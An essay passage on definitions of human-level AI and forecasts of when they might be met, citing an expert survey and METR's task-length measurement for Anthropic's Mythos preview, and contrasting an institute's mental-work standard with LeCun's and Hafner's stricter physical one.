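These dates may be too late. In the same survey, the experts' median forecast for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with more than seven months of the year left. But the definition covers every non-physical occupation, including those that depend on the kind of judgement METR found lacking, so progress on software may be a poor guide to the last few occupations.

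Even this definition requires sight, because radiologists, architects and chemists reading gels all do mostly non-physical work that depends on it. But the definition requires sight only as a skill, so a system could learn language from text, gain good vision later and still meet every condition.

LeCun's standard is stricter because it includes the physical abilities of a child or an animal. The institute's definition covers only mental work, so adding housework to it could delay the date when a machine meets it but could not bring that date forward. LeCun and Hafner don't give a year, and they disagree about what is still missing. Hafner thinks the basic method exists and needs scale, while LeCun thinks most of the industry is scaling the wrong method.

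Under the stricter standard, a machine has to learn how objects look, move and respond to touch, and text alone is very unlikely to teach it that. It could learn this from video, simulation or its own practice. But it may not need to learn language from the same sources. A robot that could do the housework while taking instructions from a language model trained mainly on text would show that this isn't necessary.
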